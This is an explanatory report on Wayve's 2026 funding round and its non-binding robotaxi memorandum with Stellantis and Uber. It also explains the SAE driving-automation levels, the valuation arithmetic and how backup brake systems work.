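# Wayve's 2026 funding and the Stellantis, Wayve and Uber robotaxi partnership

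## What is a Level 4 robotaxi, and who are Wayve, Stellantis and Uber?

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software. Level 4 is an engineering term for software that can drive without a person paying attention or stepping in, but only in the places and conditions it was designed for, such as certain roads and weather. Within those limits, a Level 4 robotaxi has no human driver responsible for it.

On 17 June 2026, Wayve, Stellantis and Uber announced a non-binding agreement to explore Level 4 robotaxis on a global scale. Wayve, a London company, writes the driving software. Stellantis, whose brands include Peugeot, Vauxhall, Fiat and Jeep, builds the cars. Uber runs the ride-hailing network that would bring the passengers. Wayve had already raised $1.2 billion in February, partly from the other two, and in September it began carrying Uber passengers in London. Those cars are not yet driverless,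 because a person sits at the wheel and can take over.

### The levels of driving automation

The levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE, an association of engineers, first issued the document in 2014 and revised it with the International Organization for Standardization in April 2021. It only defines terms and sets no safety requirements, and following it is voluntary.

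The engineers first defined the "dynamic driving task" as everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating, braking, looking out for hazards, reacting to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task doesn't include choosing the destination or departure time, so a satnav automates none of it. The engineers then sorted systems by which parts of the task the software performs and which a human still has to perform.

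| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Response when something fails | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | Human and software share | Human | Human | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Software | Human | Human | Limited conditions |
| 3 | Software | Software | Human, after an alert | Limited conditions |
| 4 | Software | Software | Software | Limited conditions |
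| 5 | Software | Software | Software | Wherever a typical driver could cope |

For the person in the front seat, the most important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a one-page chart from a public-education campaign, explains that you are driving at levels up to 2, even with your feet off the pedals and your hands off the wheel, but not from Level 3 up, even if you are in the driver's seat. At Level 3, you may stop watching the road but must stay available to take over, because the software can hand back the driving with a few seconds' notice.

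For a taxi, the line between Level 3 and Level 4 matters more, because nobody can expect a passenger in the back to take the wheel. At Level 4, the software has to deal with its own failures and, when the trip cannot go on, bring the car to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash. PAVE's example of a Level 4 system is a local driverless taxi.

A driving system at any level from 1 to 4 works only inside its operating domain (SAE's full term is "operational design domain"), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours engineers designed it for. The domain can be very narrow. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Companies can also limit the domain for commercial rather than technical reasons. You can't learn much about a system from "Level 4" alone, and SAE asks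 people to state the level and the domain together. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

Manufacturers assign the levels according to what they designed a system to do, not by measuring it. SAE's engineers concede that no set of tests could conclusively establish a system's level. When a company describes a future car as Level 4, it is therefore stating what it intends to build, which isn't evidence that the car can drive safely without a driver.

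Carmakers also use the term "Level 2++", although SAE has no such level and its document rules out fractional or qualified levels because they blur the division of work between human and software. Stellantis (2026) applied the term in May to hands-free, supervised driving in cities and on highways. In its February funding announcement, Wayve (2026) used "L2+" for much the same thing, a car that steers, navigates and responds to traffic while a driver supervises. The pluses indicate how much of a journey the software can cover. An ordinary Level 2 system keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car in front, while a Level 2++ system follows a route through junctions and city streets.

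According to Claims Journal's *Stellantis, Wayve Target 2028 Driver-Assist Launch* (2026), the driver must still watch the road and be ready to take control. That makes the system Level 2 in SAE's scheme, which has no "plus" levels. If anything, the driver's job gets harder as the software improves, because someone with little to do may stop paying attention. SAE's engineers recommend monitoring the driver at Levels 2 and 3 partly to guard against this complacency.

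### One trip across London

Suppose someone is travelling by car from King's Cross to Greenwich on a wet evening. The route runs through the City, over Tower Bridge and along Jamaica Road. On the way, a cyclist swings out around a parked van, a road crew has closed a lane near the bridge, and one of the car's cameras stops working in Bermondsey.

At Level 2, the traveller owns the car and sits in the driving seat. The software steers, brakes and follows the route, and in a Level 2++ system she may have her hands in her lap for most of the trip, but she is still the driver. She must watch for cyclists and brake if the car does not slow down for one, without waiting for a warning, because Level 2 software, as SAE defines it, will not recognise every event. She may also need to steer through roadworks. If a camera fails, she must take over at once and drive the rest of the way.

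In a Level 4 car, the passenger can sit in the back with the front seats empty. The software has to detect and respond to hazards such as cyclists, and nobody on board is there to correct its mistakes. At roadworks, the car might stop and send a request to a person in a control room, who looks through its cameras and suggests a way round. SAE calls this remote assistance, and it is compatible with Level 4 as long as the software keeps driving. Someone who steers the car over a wireless link is a remote driver, and SAE does not count that as automation. If a camera fails, the car turns on its hazard lights, pulls over, parks and calls for help. The passenger is delayed but doesn't have to do anything.

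The operating domain also determines whether the car can set off without a driver. It should not if Greenwich lies outside the domain or the rain is already heavier than the designers allowed for. If conditions move outside the domain during the trip, the software has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself.

If no camera fails and no cyclist swings out, the two journeys could look much the same from inside the car, so a smooth ride is weak evidence of the car's level of automation. The levels differ in what happens when something does go wrong, and in who is responsible for it.

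London passengers can currently take a supervised ride, in which the car drives itself through the City while a trained safety driver sits at the wheel, ready to take over from the software. The safety driver's task resembles that of a Level 2 car's owner, who must watch and step in when needed. However, SAE's engineers base the level on the design intended for production, so a system designed for Level 4 keeps that label while a test driver supervises it. This is a reasonable way to classify prototypes, but it means a company can correctly describe a car as Level 4 while still relying on a human to intervene if the software fails.

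Wayve's cars have driven in London since 2020 with the safety drivers that the law required, according to Ingenia's 2025 profile, *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. Wayve (2026) describes the public service that began in September 2026 as offering "supervised autonomous rides". "Supervised" is the more precise word. SAE's engineers avoid "autonomous" and "self-driving" because people use them for anything from a car with no driver in it to a car whose software does any part of the driving.

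### The three companies

Alex Kendall and Amar Shah founded Wayve in 2017 while they were doctoral students in engineering at Cambridge. The University of Cambridge's *Wayve unveils self-driving car trials in central London* places Kendall in Roberto Cipolla's machine intelligence group and Shah in Zoubin Ghahramani's machine learning group. Trinity College, Cambridge's *Alumnus Dr Alex Kendall accelerates the development of self-driving cars* reports that the company started in a garage. Most developers at the time relied on hand-written rules and detailed maps. Kendall wanted a single neural network to learn driving from data, an approach called end-to-end learning. According to Ingenia, the first demonstration was a car that learned to drive in a day from camera footage and a safety driver's occasional corrections. With under 40 hours of driving data from around Cambridge, the model could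 soon get round the block and respond correctly to traffic lights. In spring 2019 the company showed a car driving on roads that were new to it, using cameras and an ordinary two-dimensional map. It then moved to London. Kendall, a New Zealander, is still chief executive. Wayve licenses its driving software, which it calls the AI Driver, to carmakers. It makes no cars itself and tests the software in other companies' vehicles, such as the Ford Mustang Mach-E in which Kendall gave the interview for Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026).

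Stellantis is a large carmaker listed in New York, Milan and Paris. It owns Peugeot, Vauxhall, Fiat, Jeep, Citroën, Opel, Alfa Romeo, Chrysler, Dodge, Ram, Maserati and several other brands. For robotaxis, it offers what it calls L4-Ready Platforms, vehicle bases with the sensors and backup systems needed for driverless use. In the joint statement of 17 June, Stellantis (2026) stressed redundancy. This matters because, as in the Bermondsey camera example, a car can park itself after a part fails only if other parts can take over. Stellantis has also invested in Wayve and has two separate arrangements with the company. The May arrangement covers cars with a human driver and has a target date of 2028. The June agreement on robotaxis is a statement of intent.

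Uber started in 2010 as an app for ordering a car and says it has provided more than 75 billion trips since. Its strength in the robotaxi business is demand, since it already has riders, an app and prices in place in many cities. It buys self-driving technology from developers such as Wayve. Under the partnership that Wayve described in February, Uber is to own and operate the fleet, which would put the cars and the cost of running them on its books. Uber and Stellantis, Wayve's partners in the June agreement, are both also shareholders in Wayve.

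### Events of 2026

- 25 February: Wayve announces its $1.2 billion funding round.
- 21 May: Stellantis and Wayve announce a Level 2++ driver-assistance deal, with North America first in 2028.
- 17 June: Stellantis, Wayve and Uber announce their non-binding memorandum of understanding on Level 4 robotaxis.
- July: Wayve's employees sell $85 million of shares on the London Stock Exchange's Private Securities Market, a British first according to Young (2026), in *Wayve staff cash in $85m in UK's first private market share sale*.
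- September: Wayve and Uber launch supervised rides for the public in London.
- 22 September: Mercedes-Benz agrees to put Wayve's software into production cars within two years, as driver assistance and "not autonomy", in the words of Popa (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*.
- 23 October: Wayve, Stellantis and the chipmaker Nvidia are to work with the French government on deploying self-driving cars, reports Popa (2026), in *Wayve, Stellantis and Nvidia team up with France on self-driving cars*.
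- 9 November: CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, announces a multiyear deal to supply Wayve with computing power for training and testing its models, as reported in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Agrees to Supply Cloud Computing for Wayve's AI Driver*.

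## How much money did Wayve raise in 2026, and from whom?

Wayve raised about $1.26 billion in 2026. Most of it came in the $1.2 billion round that Wayve announced on 25 February, which valued the company at $8.6 billion. Three chip companies added $60 million in April. Uber has promised another $300 million if Wayve meets agreed targets, and Wayve counted that money in the $1.5 billion total it announced in February.

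The February round was a Series D. Start-ups usually raise money in a series of lettered rounds, selling new shares at a price agreed with investors each time. Three investors led this round: the venture-capital firms Eclipse, from California, and Balderton, from London; and SoftBank Vision Fund 2, a technology fund run by the Japanese group SoftBank. Lead investors normally negotiate the price and invest large sums.

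All three lead investors had invested in Wayve before. Eclipse and Balderton first did so in 2019, according to Balderton's *Wayve secures $1.5B to deploy its global autonomy platform*, and SoftBank led the previous round in 2024. Existing shareholders who agree to a high price also raise the paper value of the shares they already own, so the new investors' willingness to pay the same price is slightly better evidence that it was reasonable.

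### The investors and what they stand to gain

| Group | Investors | Possible gain, apart from a rise in the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Financial investors | Eclipse, Balderton, SoftBank Vision Fund 2, Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Baillie Gifford, British Business Bank, Icehouse Ventures, Schroders Capital and others | Little or none for most of them |
| Technology companies | Microsoft, Nvidia | Sales of cloud computing and chips |
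| Ride-hailing company | Uber | Driving software for its robotaxis |
| Carmakers | Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Stellantis | Driving software for their cars |
| Chip companies, from April | AMD, Arm, Qualcomm Ventures | Sales or licensing of in-car chips |

Wayve did not say in its announcement how much each investor paid.

The financial investors make money if they can later sell their shares for more, through a stock-market flotation, a takeover or a private sale. Avid Larizadeh-Duggan, who runs the Ontario pension plan's venture arm in Europe, said one reason for investing was that the field has "only a handful of serious contenders". The British Business Bank's motives are slightly different, because the British government owns it and wants domestic technology companies to grow. Ministers welcomed the round. Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, called it a "£1.5bn investment", but the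 figure was $1.5 billion, or about £1.1 billion at the exchange rate UKTN (2026) used in April.

Microsoft and Nvidia can earn money from Wayve as suppliers, without waiting to sell their shares. Microsoft supplies it with cloud computing through Azure. Nvidia makes processors for training driving models in data centres and computers for running them in cars. The Next Web's *AMD, Arm, and Qualcomm invest $60M in Wayve* describes a Nissan robotaxi prototype, shown at Nvidia's conference in March, in which two Nvidia processors ran Wayve's software. Some of what these companies invest may therefore return to them as sales. Their engineers are probably better placed than a pension fund to judge the technology, but their decision to invest is weaker evidence than a pension fund's would be that the shares are worth the price.

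Uber and the carmakers are potential customers. A carmaker that owns a small part of Wayve gets a share of the profits if the software succeeds, including profits from sales to rival carmakers. It also avoids the cost of developing everything itself. ClubAlfa pointed out in its report on the round that General Motors and Ford had stepped back from their own self-driving programmes.

Each of the three carmakers paired its investment with a product deal. Nissan signed in 2025, Stellantis in May 2026 and Mercedes-Benz in September 2026. *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles* (Musa, 2026) counts these as three agreements for consumer cars in nine months. There were also signs of the June robotaxi agreement in February. Stellantis chief executive Antonio Filosa mentioned the company's driverless vehicle platforms when he explained the investment, and Uber chief executive Dara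 Khosrowshahi said Uber would work with Wayve across several carmakers and would share more soon.

### The April extension

In April, AMD, Arm and Qualcomm Ventures invested $60 million in an extension of Wayve's Series D, after the round had been announced. AMD designs processors, Arm licenses processor designs to many other companies, and Qualcomm sells chips for phones and cars. In March, Qualcomm had agreed to offer carmakers its driving computer with Wayve's software pre-installed.

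The sum is only about 5% of the $1.2 billion, and the commercial reason seems more important. Wayve wants to sell to carmakers that have already chosen different chips, which would be harder if it were tied to Nvidia. Kendall told UKTN that carmakers need "design choice and supply chain flexibility".

Mobileye and Horizon Robotics, among others, also sell driving chips to carmakers, so The Next Web overstated the case when it concluded that Wayve now has ties to the companies behind essentially every computing platform a carmaker might use. Even when a chipmaker has invested in Wayve, engineers still have to adapt the model to each computer that uses its chips, check that it responds quickly enough and test it again.

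### Nvidia's undisclosed share

In 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $500 million in Wayve. Such letters don't normally oblige a company to pay. When the round closed, Wayve named Nvidia as a participant but didn't say how much it had invested.

Nvidia may have invested far less than $500 million in the February round, so it would be a mistake to report that figure as fact. An investment of $500 million would have made up over 40% of the round and bought nearly 6% of the company, which is possible but a lot for an investor that did not lead. Nvidia also already owned shares, having first invested in 2024, so the amount it paid in February would not reveal the size of its whole stake.

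### Uber's conditional $300 million

Uber contributed an undisclosed part of the $1.2 billion Series D. It separately committed what Wayve calls milestone-based capital, which Uber will pay only if Wayve reaches agreed targets. BusinessCloud put this second commitment at $300 million, which is the difference between the $1.2 billion round and the $1.5 billion headline figure.

The money is for putting Wayve-powered robotaxis on Uber's network in more than ten markets over several years. Wayve did not publish the targets or the dates. The targets could be technical, such as removing the safety driver, or commercial, such as opening in a certain number of cities, and the two would carry very different risks. The supervised service that began in London in September may have met one of the targets, but Uber and Wayve have not announced any payment.

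This arrangement protects Uber. If driverless service takes longer than planned, Uber keeps its money for longer, and if the service never launches, Uber may never pay. A delay would hurt Wayve by both raising its costs and holding back the payments.

In February, Kendall spoke of having "$1.5 billion secured". By April, BusinessCloud was describing Uber's part of that as "a potential further $300m". This is the better description, because Uber has signed a commitment but Wayve can't spend the money until it meets the conditions.

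### What the $8.6 billion valuation means

The $8.6 billion is a post-money valuation, which means that it includes the cash the investors had just put in. Weil, the law firm that advised Balderton, confirms this in its own notice of the deal, where it gives the value as "including the new funds". The value the investors placed on Wayve before their money arrived, known as the pre-money valuation, follows by subtraction:

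$8.6 billion − $1.2 billion = $7.4 billion

The new investors' share of the company is their money divided by the post-money value:

$1.2 billion ÷ $8.6 billion ≈ 14%

It may help to imagine that Wayve had 74 million shares before the round and sold 12 million new ones at $100 each. There would then be 86 million shares, and the buyers would own 12 million of them, or 14%. Someone who owned 10% of the company beforehand would still have 7.4 million shares, but these would now be 8.6% of the total. (The real number of shares is different. Only the proportions matter here.)

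The 14% figure assumes that all the money bought new shares. Funding rounds sometimes include purchases of existing shares from founders or early investors, and the company then issues fewer new ones. The figure also excludes the shares that Eclipse, Balderton, SoftBank, Microsoft, Nvidia and Uber owned before they invested in this round.

In February, BusinessCloud applied the $8.6 billion valuation to the full $1.5 billion, including Uber's conditional money, which would imply a pre-money valuation of $7.1 billion. Wayve and Weil both tie the $8.6 billion to the $1.2 billion round, so $7.4 billion is the safer pre-money figure. After the April extension, BusinessCloud put the valuation at "almost $9bn". If the chip companies paid the February price, their $60 million would raise it to only $8.66 billion. Adding Uber's $300 million gives $8.96 billion, so BusinessCloud may again have counted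 that money as paid.

Wayve's $8.6 billion valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares. Nobody has offered that amount for the whole company. Venture investors often receive extra rights with their shares, such as getting their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold cheaply. If the newest shares carry such rights, an ordinary share is worth less than the valuation implies. Wayve did not describe the terms of the new shares in its announcement.

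### Earlier rounds and the conflicting totals

Reports put Wayve's total funding since 2017 at either $2.5 billion or $2.8 billion. The earlier rounds largely explain the gap.

Wayve had raised $300 million before its Series C, according to Fortune (2024). SoftBank led the $1.05 billion Series C in May 2024, joined by Nvidia, a new investor, and Microsoft, an existing one, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *UK self-driving startup Wayve raises over 1 bln usd funding*. Uber joined the round in August 2024. AutoTechInsight's *Wayve secures strategic investment from Uber to further develop autonomous vehicle tech* put Wayve's total funding at that point at more than $1.3 billion, consistent with the earlier figures.

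| Date | Source of money | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2024 | Earlier rounds | $300 million | $0.30 billion |
| May 2024 | Series C | $1.05 billion | $1.35 billion |
| February 2026 | Series D | $1.2 billion | $2.55 billion |
| April 2026 | Series D extension | $60 million | $2.61 billion |
| If Wayve meets the targets | Uber's further commitment | $300 million | $2.91 billion |

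As of February, Wayve had raised about $2.55 billion, or $2.85 billion including Uber's conditional money. The two totals in circulation, $2.5 billion and $2.8 billion, are these figures cut to one decimal place. ClubAlfa's total is $2.8 billion because it counts the Uber payments. After the April extension, the best estimate of the money investors have actually handed over is about $2.6 billion. This is approximate because the $300 million for the early rounds is a round number and the table leaves out any extra that Uber paid in August 2024.

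The Next Web's account of the April investment conflicts with other reports. It said the investment brought the Series D to $1.2 billion and Wayve's funding from all rounds to about $1.5 billion. But Wayve had announced the full $1.2 billion two months before the chip companies joined, and both UKTN and BusinessCloud treat the $60 million as an addition. The $1.5 billion can't be a lifetime total either, since the Series C and Series D alone come to $2.25 billion. The most likely explanation is that The Next Web confused the total with the figure in the February headline.

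Wayve's robotaxi agreement with Stellantis and Uber did not come with new funding. A Reuters profile that Euronext carried on 1 July, two weeks after the signing, repeated the earlier $2.8 billion total. As of early December 2026, no new investment in Wayve had become public since the April extension.

Wayve did not disclose a valuation in 2024, according to Fortune, so it is unclear how much its value grew between the Series C and the Series D. In 2024 Wayve said it would use the Series C to develop and launch its first products for production vehicles. The first cars that consumers can buy with its software are due in 2027, so the Series D is partly funding the same work.

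### The employee share sale in July

These totals exclude the $85 million share sale in July. Wayve's employees sold shares they already owned, so the money went to them rather than to the company.

The sale was a tender offer, an invitation to shareholders to sell at a set price. It covered a portion of employees' vested shares, which they had earned outright, usually by staying for an agreed time. Employees of a private company can hold valuable shares but have no way to turn them into cash. A tender offer lets them do so without leaving or waiting for the company to go public. Wayve may benefit indirectly if the sale makes it easier to keep engineers.

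The sale took place on the London Stock Exchange's Private Securities Market, which operates under a British scheme called PISCES. The scheme lets investors trade shares in private companies during occasional windows, without the companies needing a full stock-market listing. Young reported that Wayve's sale was the largest PISCES deal so far.

*Wayve Launches $85M Employee Tender Offer At $8.5B Valuation* (Prior, 2026) gives the company's value in the sale as $8.5 billion, so the shares on offer would be about 1% of Wayve. If that figure is right, the price had hardly moved since February, despite the intervening deals with Stellantis and Uber. I would not read much into this, though, because a tender offer's price is often based on the last funding round.

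### Computing costs, revenue and losses

Wayve will spend some of the new money on the large amount of computing power needed to train a driving model. Under the November agreement with CoreWeave, it will use Nvidia Blackwell data-centre processors for training and simulation. Silvius Rus, Wayve's senior vice president of engineering, told EconoTimes that the company deploys only models that outperform those already on the road. Wayve therefore has to pay to train and evaluate every candidate model, including the ones it rejects.

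Wayve is paying CoreWeave as a supplier, not receiving investment from it. The companies did not disclose the contract's value, the number of processors or any minimum spending, according to *CoreWeave 擴大 AI 雲端版圖 聯手英國 Wayve 進軍自駕領域* (方, 2026). For comparison, CoreWeave's *Newsroom* lists contracts worth about $22.4 billion in total with OpenAI and one worth $6 billion with the trading firm Jane Street. Wayve's is presumably much smaller. Before the deal, Wayve was already using Weights & Biases, a CoreWeave product for tracking experiments in training AI models.

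Wayve avoids some other large costs by leaving the vehicles to carmakers and the robotaxi fleet to Uber. This is what Wayve means when it says its approach has "lower capital intensity" than that of a company that does everything itself.

Wayve did not disclose its revenue, losses or cash balance when it announced the Series D. Its licensing income is probably still small, since the first consumer cars with its software don't go on sale until 2027, so investors are likely paying for most of its work. The $1.26 billion raised in 2026 would last three years if, hypothetically, Wayve spent $420 million a year more than it earned, or two years if it spent $630 million more. Private companies in Britain have nine months after their financial year ends to file accounts, so Wayve's figures for the whole of 2026 are not due until 2027.

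## What did Stellantis, Wayve and Uber agree in June 2026?

On 17 June 2026, Stellantis, Wayve and Uber agreed to look into building and running driverless taxis together. They signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding (MoU), a written statement of shared intent from which any of them can withdraw. The companies didn't order any cars or name a first city, a launch date or a price, and they left such terms to later contracts.

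### The terms

Stellantis would design and build the vehicles, Wayve would supply the driving software, and Uber would offer rides through its app and help expand the service to new markets.

The companies plan to work together to fit the software to the vehicles, test them, validate them (gather evidence that the complete car is safe enough) and put them into service. They are aiming for cities in "Europe, North America and beyond".

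The MoU is a framework for four kinds of later contract. The right-hand column below lists the questions such contracts normally settle in the car industry. The three companies have not publicly answered any of them.

| Later contract | Questions it would normally settle |
|---|---|
| Technology development | Who pays the engineers who fit the software to the car, and who owns what they invent? |
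| Licensing | What does Wayve charge, and does it charge by the car, the mile or the trip? |
| Production | Which model will Stellantis build, how many, where and from when? |
| Vehicle procurement | Who buys the cars, at what price and with what warranty? |

Because the MoU is non-binding, Wayve and Uber could not normally sue Stellantis for lost business if it dropped the project. Such documents sometimes contain a few binding clauses on narrow matters such as confidentiality, and this one may too, since the June announcement only summarizes it.

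An MoU still lets engineers at the three companies start comparing designs before the lawyers have finished, and it gives each company a project to tell its investors about. But an MoU is easy to sign, so a signature is weak evidence that cars will follow.

The companies also kept the right to work with others. Stellantis can install a competitor's software, Wayve can license its AI Driver to other carmakers, and Uber can buy robotaxis elsewhere. All three already do. Stellantis had already signed similar agreements involving two other suppliers of driving software when Kaity Fischer, Wayve's vice president of commercial and operations, called this one a sign that "the industry is converging around Wayve's technology".

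### What the companies left open

The announcement contains no information on:

- how many cars Stellantis would build
- which city would come first
- when testing or passenger service would start
- which Stellantis model the partners would use
- what the cars, the software or a ride would cost
- who would own the cars
- who would be liable after a crash.

Uber will probably own the cars, as it is to do under its earlier deal with Wayve, which Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan also described in February. The three companies did not confirm this in their June announcement, which mentions "vehicle procurement" without naming a buyer.

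Liability could be harder to settle with three companies than with one. If a robotaxi brakes too late and hits a cyclist, the cause could be a faulty sensor that Stellantis installed, a bad decision by Wayve's model, or a dirty camera that the fleet's operator should have cleaned. The partners would need to agree who investigates, who has access to the data and who pays. None of the four planned contracts is specifically about liability or daily fleet operations, although the partners could cover both in any of them.

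### "Jointly explore" or "will deploy"?

In the announcement, Stellantis, Wayve and Uber agreed to "jointly explore the development and deployment" of Level 4 robotaxis. Several reports instead described a plan to deploy them.

Auto Express' *Stellantis, Uber and Wayve form a driverless taxi dream team* said that the robotaxis "will be deployed". It correctly noted that there were no recent details of timing or production capacity, but gave older figures instead: Uber's plan for an initial 5,000 vehicles, and a 2028 production start. Those figures come from an October 2025 agreement between Stellantis, Nvidia, Uber and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, under which Nvidia, not Wayve, would provide the driving software. They don't indicate how many cars might run on Wayve's software.

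Autocar's *Stellantis priming robotaxi-ready versions of One and van platforms* reported that Stellantis would supply vehicles for trials in ten cities, including London, starting in 2026. The companies did not announce this. Autocar probably combined the three-company partnership with a separate Wayve and Uber plan to offer rides in London, Tokyo and ten other cities, which the companies had mentioned as background. OECD's *Stellantis, Wayve, and Uber Partner to Deploy Global Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an international database of AI incidents and hazards, makes a similar mistake by listing London and Tokyo as places where the three companies' robotaxis would run.

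The Miami Herald reported the legal status correctly but also said that the companies planned to begin "immediate work" on integration and testing. The announcement gives no start date for either.

The companies are partly responsible for these errors. They put "Partner to Scale Robotaxis Globally" in the headline, wrote in the opening summary that they were "collaborating to develop and deploy" the service, and used "will" to describe each partner's job, while "non-binding" appears near the end. Where the wordings conflict, the description of the MoU deserves the most weight because it is the only part that covers the companies' obligations to one another. In the legal notice underneath, Stellantis also warns that it can't assure anyone that the deals "will be completed". Listed companies attach similar warnings to most announcements about the future, so this one doesn't indicate particular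 doubts about Wayve.

### The L4-Ready Platforms

A vehicle platform is the set of parts that several models share, such as the floor structure, suspension, steering and wiring. Stellantis's L4-Ready Platforms are versions with the extra equipment needed for driverless use. The name seems to refer to the same programme that the company called AV-Ready Platforms in 2025.

One of the two bases is a medium-sized van that Stellantis calls the K0, or eK0 in its electric form. The Peugeot e-Traveller is built on it, and a robotaxi version could carry up to eight people. The other base is for small cars. Stellantis named it as STLA Small in its 2025 agreements, but Autocar reported in June 2026 that the company was preparing a driverless version of STLA One, the successor to STLA Small. Stellantis plans to launch STLA One in 2027.

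Ned Curic, Stellantis's chief engineering and technology officer, said in June that the platforms were "designed from the ground up" for driverless operation. But eight months earlier, when it announced its agreement with the Chinese self-driving company Pony.ai, Stellantis (2025) said it had "upgraded" the van's platform for Level 4 by adding backup systems and making it compatible with advanced sensors. Curic's description may fit STLA One better, since Autocar reported that Stellantis had considered robotaxi operators' needs before launching that platform. Engineers adapting a van have less freedom in where they put second motors, cables and computers, though the result isn't necessarily less safe than a new design.

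The June version of the platforms has built-in sensors. A carmaker can fit these in the factory, protect the wiring and use the same layout on every vehicle, whereas engineers who convert finished cars have to add sensors one car at a time. Stellantis did not list the sensors or say how many there are. Wayve will need those details because it has to show that its model drives well using data from those sensors in those positions.

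Stellantis also says it is designing the vehicles for heavy use. A robotaxi earns money only when it is moving, so it spends less of the day parked than a private car does, and its brakes, doors and seats wear out sooner.

### Why a driverless car needs backup systems

In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup for a lot of equipment. A Level 4 car instead needs redundancy, which means a second part that can take over enough of the first part's work to stop the car safely.

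| System | What a driver can do if it fails | What a driverless car needs |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | Press the pedal harder | A second way to apply the brakes electronically |
| Steering | Turn the wheel without assistance | A second motor, or a motor with two independent halves |
| Electrical power | Steer and brake by muscle while the car slows | A second supply with its own wiring |
| Computing | Take over the driving | A second computer that can bring the car to a stop |

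Stellantis mentions redundancy in all its robotaxi announcements but does not say which of these parts it has duplicated. The table shows what driverless use generally requires, not a confirmed specification of Stellantis's vans.

STLA One will be the first Stellantis platform with steer-by-wire, in which an electric motor turns the road wheels on electronic command, with no steering column linking them to the steering wheel. This suits driving software, which gives electronic commands. But without a column, a human driver can't turn the wheels by hand if the electronics fail, so the system needs a backup whether or not there is a driver.

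### When the main brake controller fails

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles an hour along a busy street when its main brake controller stops working. This computer manages the pressure at each wheel, prevents skidding and, in many newer cars, provides the extra force that makes the pedal easy to press.

When a car has a driver, the outcome is usually undramatic. A warning light comes on, and in most cars on the road today the pedal still pushes fluid through pipes to the brakes, so the driver presses harder, allows more distance, pulls over and calls a breakdown service. A safety driver in a test car can do the same.

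In a driverless car, nobody can press the pedal. If the software asks the failed controller to brake, nothing happens. An electric car could still slow down by using its motor as a generator, and it could apply its parking brake, but neither is a full replacement for the ordinary brakes in an emergency. With a proper backup, events should go roughly as follows:

1. The second controller detects that the first has stopped responding and takes over the brakes, drawing power from a separate supply.
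2. It reports the fault to the driving software, which slows down and leaves a longer gap to the vehicle in front.
3. The software looks for a safe place to stop, pulls in and turns on the hazard lights.
4. The car holds itself still and alerts the fleet's operator, who sends help and another car for the passenger.

The first step has to be fast. At 30 miles an hour a car covers about 13 metres every second, so a one-second gap between the two controllers could make the car stop on a pedestrian crossing instead of behind it. Once the second controller has taken over, the car can't simply finish the trip, because it no longer has a spare.

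For this sequence to work, Stellantis has to provide the second controller, and Wayve's software has to respond sensibly to a signal that the brakes are weaker. If the computer running Wayve's model fails, a program on another computer must stop the car. The companies have not said which of them would write that program.

Two controllers are also of limited use if one fault can disable both. As a hypothetical example, suppose a main brake controller fails once in every 100,000 hours of driving, and 5,000 robotaxis each drive ten hours a day. The fleet would drive 50,000 hours a day, so a main controller would fail about every two days. If the backup is just as reliable, fails independently and has to work for only 30 seconds while the car stops, the chance that it fails in that time is about 1 in 12 million, so a car in the fleet would almost never lose both.

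But suppose 1% of failures disable both controllers, perhaps because water gets into a connector they share or because both run the same faulty code. The fleet would then have a car without its main brakes about every 200 days. To avoid this, engineers separate the wiring and power supplies and may use different designs for the two controllers. The car also has to test the backup regularly, since the backup could otherwise fail unnoticed and not work when needed.

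### Stellantis's other robotaxi agreements

The Wayve agreement was the fourth robotaxi MoU that Stellantis announced in eight months, all of them non-binding. The first, with Pony.ai, came on 17 October 2025. On 28 October, Stellantis (2025) announced one with Nvidia, Uber and Foxconn. In December, Stellantis (2025) added one with Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing company that competes with Uber.

| Announced | Partners | Driving software | Vehicle base | Plans |
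|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | Pony.ai | Pony.ai | Electric medium van | Tests in Luxembourg within months, then other European cities from 2026 |
| 28 October 2025 | Nvidia, Uber, Foxconn | Nvidia | Medium van and STLA Small | 5,000 vehicles to start with, first in the United States; production from 2028 |
| 9 December 2025 | Bolt | Not named | Electric medium van and STLA Small | European trials from 2026; production from 2029 |
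| 17 June 2026 | Wayve, Uber | Wayve | Not named | Europe, North America and beyond; no dates |

Stellantis's October agreement with Nvidia and its June agreement with Wayve both include Uber, but they use different driving software. The paragraph on the MoU's legal status is almost word for word the same in both, including the list of four later contracts. It is probably Stellantis's standard wording, so we can infer little from it about what the company wants from Wayve in particular.

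In October the partners named the vehicles, an initial number of them, the first country and a production year, although none of this was binding. In June they gave none of these details, probably because the plan with Wayve was at an earlier stage, though they may instead have become more careful about publishing targets.

A sceptic would say that Stellantis has so many partners because it isn't committed to any of them. It can announce a robotaxi strategy several times without ordering parts or reserving a factory. The same criticism applies to Uber, which, according to InsideEVs' *Uber, Stellantis, And Wayve Want To Blanket The World In Robotaxis*, seems to have spent a year "attaching itself to every major robotaxi effort it can". The Miami Herald mentions that Uber is investing more than $1 billion in robotaxis with the electric-car maker Rivian, and the June agreement contains no commitment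 near that size.

There is a good case for Stellantis working with several developers. Much of the work on backup brakes, steering and power is the same whichever software drives the car, so each extra partner could add sales without requiring a completely new vehicle. Choosing one developer now would be risky, because nobody yet knows which will get permission to run without a driver in which countries. Stellantis also has ties to Wayve beyond the MoU. It owns shares in the company and plans to use its software for driver assistance in North America from 2028, as Claims Journal reported.

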